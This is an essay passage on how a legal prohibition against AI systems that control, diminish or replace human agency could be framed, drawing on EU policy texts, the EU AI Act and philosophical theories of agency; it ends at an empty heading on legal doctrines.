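# Prohibiting AI systems that diminish or replace human agency: concepts, legal tests and technical limits

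## The principle and what it leaves undefined

The principle that artificial intelligence (AI) must not control people or replace human agency is common in AI ethics and policy. Human agency is, roughly, the capacity of people, alone or together, to form their own aims, choose for reasons and have their choices affect what happens. Expert groups, campaigners and government advisers have published versions of the principle since at least 2019, mostly in documents without legal force, but parts of it are now binding law, chiefly in the European Union's AI Act. The versions express a similar concern in different terms, and the differences matter when someone has to decide whether a particular product breaks the rule.

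### Four published versions

The European Commission convened the independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. Its mandate was to draft ethics guidelines and then policy and investment recommendations, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* appeared on 8 April 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments, according to the announcement reproduced by TALP (2019), a research centre in Barcelona. The guidelines' key sentence is that AI systems should not “unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans”.

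Courts have long experience with two of the six verbs, “coerce” and “deceive”. Manipulation has no agreed definition, and “condition” and “herd” belong more to behavioural psychology and crowd management than to law. The adverb also allows a system to subordinate people if the subordination is justified, and the sentence contains no standard for deciding when it is. The positive half of the principle, as summarised in Freshfields' *Building trustworthy AI: Commission publishes new AI ethical guidelines*, is that AI should “complement and empower” human skills. The guidelines also include a separate requirement of human agency, which PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, guidance from an EU research project, explains as users' ability to make informed, autonomous decisions. The subtitle of AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* accuses industry of having defused the guidelines. That complaint is fair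 for the autonomy sentence, which is not a red line because it allows an exception for any good justification.

By 2026, concern about AI influencing people had widened to include AI replacing them. The preamble to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) describes a “race to replace” people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles. The declaration says that humans “should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems” and should have the authority and capacity to override those systems. It also says that AI should not “supplant” family, friendship and faith communities, and should be designed to “empower, rather than enfeeble” users.

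The coalition behind these lines is unusually broad. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release of 4 March, lists Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice and Ralph Nader, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. They endorsed “the spirit” of 33 principles, which probably helps explain why the coalition is so broad. Hardin also reports a poll in which 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. This is weak evidence of support for a rule against systems that weaken or replace human decision-making, because the statement is about control of AI.

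The International Forum on Digital and Democracy's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of Mind* (2026), dated 12 February, comes closest to a legal test. Its signatories, among them Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, want limits on human-like AI services “whose purpose or foreseeable effect is to establish simulated intimacy”. A provider that never meant its users to fall in love with a chatbot would still be covered if anyone could have predicted it. But the signatories want no one to engineer such services to “replace social interaction, control users' psychology, or induce addiction as a design goal”, and a design goal is a matter of intent. A service can therefore fall under the limits because of its foreseeable effect, but breaching them requires intent.

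The most recent version of the principle comes from two bodies that advise the Commission, one of senior scientists and one of ethics experts. On 16 November 2026 they issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice, and that developers and users need to test, supervise and safeguard AI more strictly where the risks are high, where the system acts largely on its own or where its introduction would be hard to undo. Human agency appears in the subtitle and at the end of the abstract, where it comes last in a list of things to safeguard, after security, fundamental rights and democratic accountability. The abstract does not define human agency or specify any act that would violate it.

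The verbs in these texts describe three different wrongs. "Coerce", "deceive" and "manipulate" refer to control, which means steering what someone does by bypassing or overpowering their judgement. "Replace" and "supplant" refer to replacement, where a system makes a decision or fills a role that a person otherwise would have. "Enfeeble" refers to diminishment, a lasting reduction in someone's ability, options or authority to decide. These wrongs can occur separately. For example, a payroll program that replaces clerks doesn't have to deceive anyone, and a scam chatbot may control its victim for an afternoon without replacing anyone.

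The texts are also unclear about whose agency counts. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary on the joint statement, describes a hypothetical housing clerk who has forty minutes to check a ranked list of two hundred applicants, or twelve seconds a name. She may move anyone up or down but cannot see what the ranking left out, and the applicants have no part in the process. A rule that protects the clerk's power to override the list may do nothing for the applicants.

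Human control of AI is also distinct from the protection of human agency. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. But an employer or a government with full control of its AI system could still use it to control other people.

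### One navigation app, two readings

A driver using an ordinary navigation app enters a destination, the app compares routes using live traffic data, and a recorded voice announces each turn.

Read literally, nearly every version of the principle condemns a navigation app. The app replaces the driver's decision about which route to take. Drivers who follow its directions for years may never learn the streets, so it plausibly enfeebles them. When the provider sends one car in three down a side road to relieve a jam, it herds them. The same reasoning applies to spam filters, thermostats, autopilots and automatic gearboxes, because taking over decisions is most of what automation does. No authority could enforce such a broad rule evenly, so it would have to choose its targets without any guidance from the rule.

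Suppose instead that the rule covers only systems whose makers intend to take away people's agency. It would not cover the navigation app, whose provider wants to get people to their destinations and earn money by it. The driver chose to install the app, can ignore any instruction and can switch it off, so this is delegation, a person's own choice to let something else decide, on terms they can revise. But the maker of a companion chatbot that keeps lonely teenagers talking until three in the morning also has other aims, such as revenue, engagement or even company for the lonely. Hardly anyone builds a product to destroy agency for its own sake, and nobody writes that aim into a specification, so the rule would almost never apply.

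A workable rule has to classify small variations on the app example. A restaurant chain might pay the provider to send drivers past its branches while the screen still shows the route as the fastest. Or a delivery firm might order its drivers to follow the app and dock their pay for every departure from the route. The firm's drivers use the same software as consumers and nobody deceives them, but they can no longer revise the terms. The responsible party also differs. The provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, arranged the paid detours. The delivery firm is a deployer, a body that uses the system in its own work, and a rule addressed only to developers would not cover it.

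### The parts of a prohibition

A prohibition that can tell these cases apart needs seven parts.

| Part | What it settles | In the navigation example |
|---|---|---|
| Protected interest | What the rule is for, and whose interest it is | The driver's choice of route, or the peace of residents on the side road |
| Forbidden act | The conduct that breaks the rule | Presenting a paid detour as the fastest route |
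| Purpose or intent | Whether the actor must have aimed at the result, or need only have been able to foresee it | Selling detours deliberately, or tuning the app for advertising income and getting detours as a by-product |
| Threshold of harm | How much is too much | Two lost minutes once, or an hour a week for a million drivers |
| Exceptions | When otherwise forbidden conduct is lawful | Police steer traffic away from a fire |
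| Addressee | Who has to obey | The app's provider, or the delivery firm |
| Sanction | What follows a breach | A fine, damages, or an order to withdraw the feature |

The published versions leave different things undefined. The 2019 guidelines use the word "unjustifiably" without saying what would count as a justification. The grammatical subject of that sentence, and of many lines in the Future of Life Institute's declaration, is "AI systems". Since a court cannot fine a system, this wording leaves open who must comply. The declaration does include criminal penalties for executives, but only for prohibited systems aimed at children and for systems that cause catastrophic harm. These penalties would not cover a product that slowly enfeebles adults.

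Thresholds for how much agency people may lose are the element most often missing. The Future of Life Institute's coalition comes close to setting one in its principle on societal lock-in, under which AI development must not “severely” limit humanity's future options or “irreversibly” limit its agency over its future. Those terms suit harms to humanity as a whole, but they are little help in deciding how much map-reading skill one driver may lose.

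Campaigners for a treaty have deliberately chosen narrow prohibitions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organised by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, defines a red line as a specific prohibition on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit “under any circumstances”, which leaves no room for exceptions. One example would ban systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations simultaneously. This combines a forbidden act with thresholds of capability and scale, so it would not cover a chatbot of ordinary persuasiveness that manipulates one user at a time. The organisers accept this gap because they regard red lines as the minimum on which rival states can agree. For enforcement, they propose a list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee both.

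### Bans, duties, designs and technical limits

Even after settling all seven parts, a legislator must choose between a ban, a duty of care and a design requirement. A ban forbids an act, however carefully it is done. A duty of care requires someone to take reasonable steps to prevent a harm, so a breach depends on what a careful provider or deployer would have done. A design requirement prescribes a property of the product, which an inspector can check before anyone is harmed.

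The Future of Life Institute's declaration includes a prohibition, design requirements and a duty of care. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable and strong public support for it. It also calls for an off-switch in powerful systems, and for AI that does the work of doctors, lawyers or therapists to meet the duties those professions owe, including the duty of care. The line on enfeeblement is worded as a design requirement but is hard to apply as one, because whether a product empowers its users depends on what happens to them over months or years, which an inspector cannot determine on the day of sale. A duty of care that includes watching for enfeeblement and responding to it would be more suitable. The exit routes and dependency warnings that the International Forum on Digital and Democracy wants from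 providers are easier to inspect, because an inspector can check whether a product has an exit route.

A legal prohibition also differs from a technical one. Legislators threaten people and companies with a penalty, but the forbidden act remains possible. Engineers can instead train a system to refuse, filter its outputs or leave a function out, which makes the act difficult or impossible regardless of intent. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* makes a related distinction between rules on how people use AI (no delegation of nuclear launch authority) and rules on what a system can do (no self-replication without explicit human authorisation). The navigation provider could remove any code that ranks routes by payment, but it could hardly make the app detect that a delivery firm docks pay for detours, because the app doesn't handle payroll data. A statute could prohibit docking pay, but enforcing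 it requires an inspector, a complaint and a case, and drivers lose money in the meantime.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, combines these forms and sorts them by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, distinguishes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices. They include harmful manipulation and deception, harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, social scoring, and emotion recognition in workplaces and education.
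- **High risk.** Systems for purposes such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, managing workers and assessing credit are lawful if they meet requirements, human oversight among them.
- **Limited risk.** Transparency duties apply.
- **Minimal or no risk.** The Act imposes no specific requirements.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which developers build into many different products.

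None of the listed bans forbids replacing human decisions as such. If the delivery firm's use of the navigation app came under the Act at all, it would most likely count as worker management, which the Act regulates rather than bans.

Providers carry most of the obligations for high-risk systems. But a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it sells a third party's system under its own brand, modifies it substantially or turns it to a high-risk use, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover. It also reports that the Commission estimates the extra compliance cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each.

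An amending regulation of 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and penalties, except fines for providers of those models |
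| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement starts |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research counts only one published standard for high-risk systems by October 2026. Design requirements take time because someone has to define adequate oversight of a CV-sorting program before anyone can test for it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk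 systems and that the amendments mainly gave legislators more time. The ban on harmful manipulation is already in force and enforceable by fines, while the high-risk rules will not apply to the systems employers and banks use to rank applicants until December 2027.

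## What human agency means in philosophy

A prohibition on diminishing human agency has to specify what people should keep. Philosophers have given six main answers. The most basic is the capacity to act for a reason, and the other five add conditions: endorsing one's own desires, planning over time, having real options, being free of other people's arbitrary power, and having relationships that support choice. The first three answers concern a person's mind, and the last three concern their situation. An inspector can examine a situation much more easily than a mind, so the choice of answer also affects what anyone could enforce.

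### Acting for reasons

The British philosopher Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why are you doing that?" applies, when it asks for the person's reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, describes this approach as strikingly social, since it starts from what people can ask one another rather than from states inside the head. A man who says he knocked a cup off the table because something startled him has given a cause but no reason. Someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question, but someone who answers "For no particular reason" accepts it, so people can act intentionally on a whim.

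Davidson (2001) argued in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers from 1963 onwards, that a person's primary reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The attitude and belief must also cause the action. For example, someone may want to lose weight and believe that exercise helps, yet exercise purely to please a friend. On Davidson's account, the only difference between a reason the person has and the reason they act on is that the second causes the action.

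One action can fit many descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. His action is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but unintentional under the description "alerting the prowler". A person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under at least one description. Someone who spills coffee thinking it is tea is still the agent of the spill, because they meant to spill what was in the cup. They would not be the agent if the coffee spilled because a neighbour jiggled their hand.

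According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe and Davidson established the standard conception of action, but much of the later interest in agency came from resistance to equating it with intentional action. The standard conception cannot support a prohibition on its own, because it implies that people lose agency only when their behaviour stops being action at all, which almost never happens. For example, if a navigation app is paid to route a driver past a restaurant, she still makes each turn intentionally, so on this view she keeps her agency.

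Anscombe's question still helps identify what has gone wrong in such cases. If someone asks the driver why she is taking a paid detour, she can only answer that she did not know she was. The housing clerk who has twelve seconds for each name knows that she is approving a list and can say why. However, she cannot tell an applicant why he came 140th and not 139th. Signing the list is her own action, but nobody in the office ranked that applicant for a reason.

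### Endorsing one's own desires

People can also act for reasons and wish that they hadn't. Davidson discussed the person who acts against their own best judgement, and who then finds something in their own conduct that they cannot understand. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made conflicts of this kind the centre of a theory of free will in 1971. Course notes from Pomona College give the definitions:

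- A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act.
- A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire.
- A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition with a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients. The doctor has a second-order desire because he wants to have the craving, but he has no second-order volition because he doesn't want it to move him to take the drug. Frankfurt called creatures with no second-order volitions "wantons". A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants but doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. An unwilling addict does care, so when the craving moves him to take the drug anyway,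 he can meaningfully describe it as a force other than his own.

On this account, a person loses agency when they are moved by a desire they reject. A teenager who is still talking to a companion chatbot at three in the morning, and who wishes she wanted to sleep, resembles the unwilling addict. Anscombe's question would not reveal the problem, because the teenager can say exactly why she is typing. A contented user may resemble the willing addict, who is pleased with his addiction. Scanlon explains that the willing addict acts freely but lacks free will, since it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on. A survey of user satisfaction could not distinguish him from someone who could stop.

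The Pomona notes raise two familiar problems. The first is a regress. If second-order volitions determine what a person really wants, it is unclear why third-order volitions should not override them. The second is that outside causes, such as upbringing, might produce the agreement between a person's desires and their volitions.

Derk Pereboom's *Living Without Free Will* (2001) uses four versions of a story to argue that people are not responsible for actions determined by outside causes. In each version, a man called Plum kills someone for personal advantage. In the first, neuroscientists directly manipulate his brain so that he reasons selfishly. In the second, they only program him at the start of his life to reason that way. In the third, his household and community train him into it as a child. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything.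 Each time, Plum wants to kill, endorses that desire and responds to reasons. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between neighbouring cases is relevant to responsibility, so he is not responsible in the last case either. Michael McKenna replied in 2008 that the argument can be run in reverse, because someone who starts out confident that the ordinary Plum could be responsible has grounds to doubt Pereboom's verdict on the first case.

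A legislator can leave that dispute open, because a rule against manipulation concerns the neuroscientists' conduct, not Plum's guilt. But the example does show that users' endorsement of the desires a product gave them is a weak defence for its provider if the product also produced the endorsement. John Christman has proposed a historical test instead, under which a desire is a person's own only if, after attending to how it developed, they would not resist that process. This seems to me the right direction for a rule, although a thorough enough manipulator could also weaken the capacity to resist.

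### Planning over time

The American philosopher Michael Bratman moved attention from single actions to how people act over time. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) identifies three features that distinguish adult humans from merely purposive agents: they reflect on their motives, they form plans and policies in advance, and they see themselves as the same agent throughout activities that they begin, develop and finish.

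Most plans are partial. A woman who decides in March to visit her sister in August has settled where she will be, but not how she will get there. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, describes such plans as raising problems about means, filtering the possible solutions and guiding action. The woman now has to find a train, and will turn down work that clashes with the visit.

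A program that picks the train fills a gap she left on purpose, so her plan survives. She would lose something if a program chose which relatives she visited, or if recommended videos kept taking up the evenings she had set aside for packing. The planning account can therefore separate harmless automation from harmful automation better than the previous two accounts, because it distinguishes between systems that carry out a person's plans, set them or disrupt them.

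Both Frankfurt and Bratman describe competent adults. Frankfurt counted young children among the "wantons", who have desires but no second-order volitions, and Bratman explicitly limits his claims to adults in a broadly modern world. A rule that protected only second-order volitions and long-range plans would do little for small children, who have hardly any of either. Children have an interest in developing the capacity for both, and an AI system could damage that development without overriding any plan.

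### Real options and unused power

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen asks what people are able to do and be. He compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. Both may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen's Dewey Lectures, treats well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither reducible to the other. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* sets out the four resulting categories, which separate well-being from a person's wider goals, and achieving either from being free to achieve it. A diet app that locked the fridge could improve its owner's well-being while reducing her freedom to pursue goals she ranks above her health.

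The number of options a person has left is a poor measure of how much autonomy they have lost. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on, who can choose when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. The man has plenty of choices but no real autonomy, because these choices are all trivial. An app that lets users choose from forty ringtones but offers only one lender has the same defect.

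How people come to act matters as well as what they can do. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen describes Natasha, who would like to go out for the evening. If the authorities force her to stay at home, they plainly violate her freedom. If they order her to go out, she does what she would have chosen anyway, but they still violate what Sen calls the process aspect of her freedom.

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, described a man who has no alternative but is never coerced. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He will intervene, by threat, potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain, only if Jones is about to decide against his wishes. He can tell in advance because Jones's face always twitches in a certain way before he makes one choice and never before the other. Jones decides, for his own reasons,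 to do what Black wants, so Black never acts. Frankfurt held Jones exactly as responsible as if Black had been absent, since Black's readiness to intervene had no effect on what happened. A footnote allows readers to replace Black with a machine programmed to do the same. Frankfurt concluded that inability to do otherwise excuses people only if they acted *only* because of it.

Philosophers have criticized the example for over fifty years. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains the "flicker of freedom" reply: the device needs a prior sign, and if Jones could have produced or withheld that sign, he had a slight alternative after all. Kadri Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, agrees with Frankfurt that responsibility is compatible with determinism but considers the example a bad argument for that view. John Martin Fischer's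 reading in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) is more useful here. He separates responsibility from control and argues that one can accept Frankfurt's verdict about responsibility without supposing that Jones has control.

The distinction matters because a regulator cannot infer from Jones's responsibility whether to permit what Black does. Suppose that one of the delivery firm's drivers would have taken the app's route even without the threat to his pay. He drives for his own reasons and is responsible for how he drives. But the employer still threatens his pay if he takes any other route, and if drivers could complain only after disobeying the app, his case would never come up.

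The Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit gives the most direct account of what is wrong with diminishing human agency. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defined freedom as non-domination. People lack this freedom when someone else can interfere in their choices on an arbitrary basis. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an unwelcome order. The slave does as he pleases, but he is still unfree because he depends on the master's permission and has reason to stay in his favour. In later work, Pettit replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", so the test became whether the person subject to a power also controls how the other party uses it.

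On Pettit's account, Black dominates Jones even though he never interferes. A landlord who can remotely lock a tenant's front door at will might dominate the tenant in the same way, as might a provider that can change a care robot's behaviour overnight without answering to anyone. The main objection comes from defenders of a simpler idea of freedom, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who argue that an unused power reduces freedom only in so far as its holder is likely to use it. On their view, a master who was certain never to interfere would take away no freedom. Pettit's account may also be too broad. Almost everyone is at the mercy of somebody, if only of a crowd that could gang up on them, so a ban on all unchecked power would cover most of social life. The account is therefore a better basis for a duty to put checks on power than for an outright ban. It also has a practical advantage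 over the first three accounts, because an inspector can establish who is able to lock the door without knowing anyone's state of mind.

### Agency that depends on other people

Frankfurt's and Bratman's agents seem to need little from other people. Feminist philosophers objected to this picture, and Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected many of their arguments in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). The modest version of the relational view is causal. People learn to deliberate by talking with parents, friends and teachers, and may lose confidence in their own judgement if nobody takes it seriously. The stronger version is constitutive, meaning that certain social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, who defends a constitutive view, gives the example of a woman who sincerely embraces a life of subservience under the Taliban. The woman may satisfy every test of endorsement,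 but Oshana denies that she is autonomous, since other people have authority over nearly everything she does.

Christman objects that this makes autonomy depend on living in ways that philosophers approve of, and that officials could use that judgment to disregard what the woman says she wants. Under a strong relational rule for AI, an authority might decide that a widower who prefers a chatbot to the local social club has lost his agency, whatever he thinks about it. The causal version avoids this problem and still covers a harm that the other accounts miss. If a companion chatbot gradually displaces the friends who used to tell someone when he was wrong, he may lose a capacity for self-criticism, even though he endorses every conversation and can leave at any time.

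### When a tool becomes part of the agent

This section has so far treated the agent as ending at the skin. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers dispute this, starting with the computer game Tetris, in which players must fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button. Players often rotate shapes on the screen to find out whether they fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if such a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count as thinking outside it.

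Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and goes there. Inga remembers the address and goes there too. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that even before he looked, Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street. Gertler separates the claim that cognitive processing can extend outside the head from the claim that beliefs can, and considers the second more contentious.

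Otto's notebook has four features that support the conclusion. He rarely acts without consulting it when its information is relevant, he can easily access that information, he automatically endorses what he finds, and he consciously endorsed each entry when he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers regard the fourth as arguable, but I think it is the most important for a rule on AI. A navigation app may have the first three features for a driver who relies on it daily, but she never endorsed its routes beforehand, and the provider can change how it ranks them without telling her. Otto can sensibly trust notes he wrote himself, but the same automatic trust in software that someone else can rewrite leaves a person open to control.

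Clark and Chalmers add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. Taking or altering Otto's notebook would then be closer to injury than to theft. A regulator who withdraws a memory aid because its users have become dependent on it could injure them in the same way. Whether or not the notebook is literally part of Otto's mind, dependence is a poor reason to ban a tool when people would be less capable without it.

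### Choosing to hand over a decision

Clark and Chalmers also suggest that a trusted secretary or accountant might embody some of a person's beliefs. Such relationships usually involve delegation, which is the hardest case for a rule against replacing human decisions. When a person delegates to an AI system, the system takes a decision that the person would otherwise have taken, but only because the person wanted it to. The argument that such delegation exercises agency rather than diminishing it has three premises.

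Premise 1: People exercise agency by forming aims, choosing for reasons and making their choices count.

Premise 2: Choosing who or what will make another decision is itself a choice, which people can make for reasons and to pursue their own aims.

Premise 3: As long as people can revise or end the arrangement, the delegate's decisions carry out their choice and do not displace it.

Conclusion: People who delegate on terms they can revise exercise agency, and the delegate's decisions do not diminish it.

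The first premise is a definition, and the second is hard to deny for anyone who has hired an accountant. The third raises most of the difficulty. Anscombe discussed a man who directs a building project without seeing it. He knows what is happening on the site because he ordered it, but she asked what that knowledge amounts to if the builders do not carry out his orders. The same limit applies to anyone who delegates. Their choice determines the result only to the extent that the delegate does what they asked, and if they cannot check, they can only hope that the delegate has done it.

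Ulysses presents a different difficulty. In the *Odyssey* he wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to bind him tighter if he begs for release. He does beg, and they ignore him. During the song he cannot revise anything, so Premise 3 as it stands does not cover him, yet having himself tied to the mast seems to be a successful exercise of agency. On Frankfurt's theory, this is because the crew enforce the desire that Ulysses wants to be moved by. Pettit would not call the crew's interference domination, because they act on Ulysses' instructions. Pettit's example is a friend who keeps the key to one's drinks cupboard and has promised to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice.

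Premise 3 therefore needs to allow people to give up the power to revise temporarily, provided they set the scope and end of the restriction beforehand. Self-exclusion from gambling sites works this way, and a rule requiring an override to be available at all times would prohibit it.

But Ulysses is an easy case, because the Sirens bypass his judgement and he is later glad that nobody listened to him. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a harder one. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit great estates and fears that age will make him selfish. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. Years later he asks her to revoke it. Perhaps his character has decayed, as he predicted, or perhaps he has reconsidered and learned something. If he has learned something, holding him to the document lets his less informed younger self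 overrule him. Software that enforces commitments cannot easily distinguish between these possibilities, which is a reason to keep such commitments short.

John Stuart Mill considered the extreme case in *On Liberty* (1859). He generally opposed interference with choices that affect only the chooser, but held that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. Mill argued that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and that by selling himself he gives up all future use of it. The principle of freedom, he wrote, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Critics such as Joel Feinberg have replied that this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book, since people make irrevocable choices all the time and a man might rationally sell himself to pay for his children's escape from famine. Mill himself conceded that ordinary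 life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom. Slavery differs from Ulysses' arrangement because it covers everything and never ends. No plausible consumer product would require that in a single contract, so Mill's argument sets an outer limit but doesn't settle most real cases.

Raz asked when anyone should follow an authority. His normal justification thesis holds that one person normally has authority over another if the other would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by deciding alone. The directives should rest on those same reasons, and they replace the person's own weighing of them. A driver in a strange city who reaches her hotel sooner by following the app has good reason to follow it without second-guessing each turn. The detour that the restaurant paid for fails Raz's test, because the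 payment gives her no reason to take it. Raz also recognised that in some matters, presumably including whom to marry, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

There are two objections to using Raz's thesis to defend delegation. First, Stephen Darwall has argued that expertise alone gives nobody a right to be obeyed. I may have every reason to take a brilliant financial adviser's advice, but I violate no authority of hers if I ignore it. Second, the thesis does not require consent. A system that chose better jobs for people than they would choose themselves could satisfy it even if they protested. The thesis can help explain why it is reasonable to delegate, but justifying the delegation also requires the person's own choice.

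Even with the amendment and the support of Raz's work, the argument for delegation has three weaknesses. The first is that people may agree only because the alternatives are bad. The delivery driver accepted the app along with the job, and if he needs the job, his acceptance is weak evidence that he agreed freely.

The argument also applies only to those who delegate. A housing office that lets software rank applicants may be exercising its own judgement well, but the applicants did not choose to delegate. When one party delegates a decision, the people it affects often lose any human decision-maker, and Premise 2 cannot justify that loss to them.

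The third weakness is the most serious, and neither the Ulysses example nor Mill's discussion addresses it. Someone may delegate a thousand small decisions, each on revisable terms, and slowly lose the skill needed to revise any of them. A driver who never learned the streets can still delete her navigation app, but she would then struggle to find her way home. Premise 3 refers to people who *can* revise the arrangement, which must mean that they have the ability and a tolerable alternative as well as permission. If they lose the ability or the alternative, delegation has become replacement, even though they never chose the change.

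### Individuals and groups

People also decide things together, as councils, unions and families. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) surveys the dispute about whether groups are agents. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules turn the acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation. Christian List and Philip Pettit consider firms, courts and states real agents if they have representations of the world, motivations and the capacity to act on both. Manuel Velasquez objects that actions always originate in members and that groups have intentions only in an "as if" sense. H. D. Lewis argued in 1948 that only individuals act and are responsible for what they do. Bratman takes a position between these, explaining shared agency through individuals' interlocking plans without supposing a group mind.

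A rule on AI can avoid most of this dispute. Suppose a town council adopts software that drafts the whole budget, and the councillors approve its draft each year because nobody has time to prepare another. No councillor has lost any personal ability, option or aim. List and Pettit would say that the council has lost agency, while Velasquez would say that its members have lost their part in deciding together. Both sides can agree on the remedy, which is to restore the members' power to amend the budget and the time to use it.

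Which collectives deserve to have their agency protected is a separate question. Fourie classes the corporation as a collective, legal and *non-human* agent. He classes a people or nation as a collective of humans, and lists the moral agency of such a collective as contested. A prohibition that protects human agency should cover citizens whose council no longer deliberates. There is no obvious reason for it to cover a company whose pricing software has made its sales committee redundant, except for the sake of the people who sat on the committee.

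A group can also lose agency without any of its members noticing a loss. One driver who follows a navigation app changes nothing for anyone else. But when most drivers in a city follow the same app, the provider's ranking of routes largely determines which streets are quiet, something residents might once have settled by debate at a public meeting.

### Four questions to ask of a system

The six accounts lead to different verdicts, but the losses they identify fall under four questions.

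1. **Ability.** Can people still form aims, weigh reasons and act on them, including well enough to check the system or do without it?
2. **Ownership of aims.** Are the aims they pursue their own, and would they still accept them if they knew how the system had shaped them?
3. **Range of options.** Which worthwhile alternatives can they actually take, and at what cost?
4. **Authority over the outcome.** Who can settle or overrule the decision, and do the people subject to that power have any control over it?

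The answers can differ even for the same software, as the first two rows below illustrate.

| Person and system | Ability | Ownership of aims | Range of options | Authority over the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who chose a navigation app | Map-reading may fade | Her own | Wider, since she can reach unfamiliar places | Hers |
| Delivery driver under orders to follow it | Map-reading may fade | His own, as far as the route goes | Narrower, since other routes cost him pay | The firm's |
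| Teenager with a companion chatbot | May lose practice at friendship | In doubt | Narrower if friends drift away | Formally hers |
| Housing applicant on a ranked list | Unchanged | His own | Depends on his rank | The housing office's |

These answers mean little without a baseline. The housing applicant also had no authority over the list when a clerk compiled it by hand, but the clerk had weighed his case and could tell him why he came 140th. The applicant has lost that explanation if the software replaced such a clerk, but he may have lost nothing if it replaced one who took bribes.

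## What human agency means in law

The law has no single definition of human agency. Courts and legislatures protect parts of it through separate doctrines developed for different disputes. A criminal court has to decide whether to punish someone, a civil court whether to enforce a bargain, and a hospital whether it may operate on a patient. English and American courts have worked out most of the tests for these decisions in detail.

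### Acts, capacity and threats

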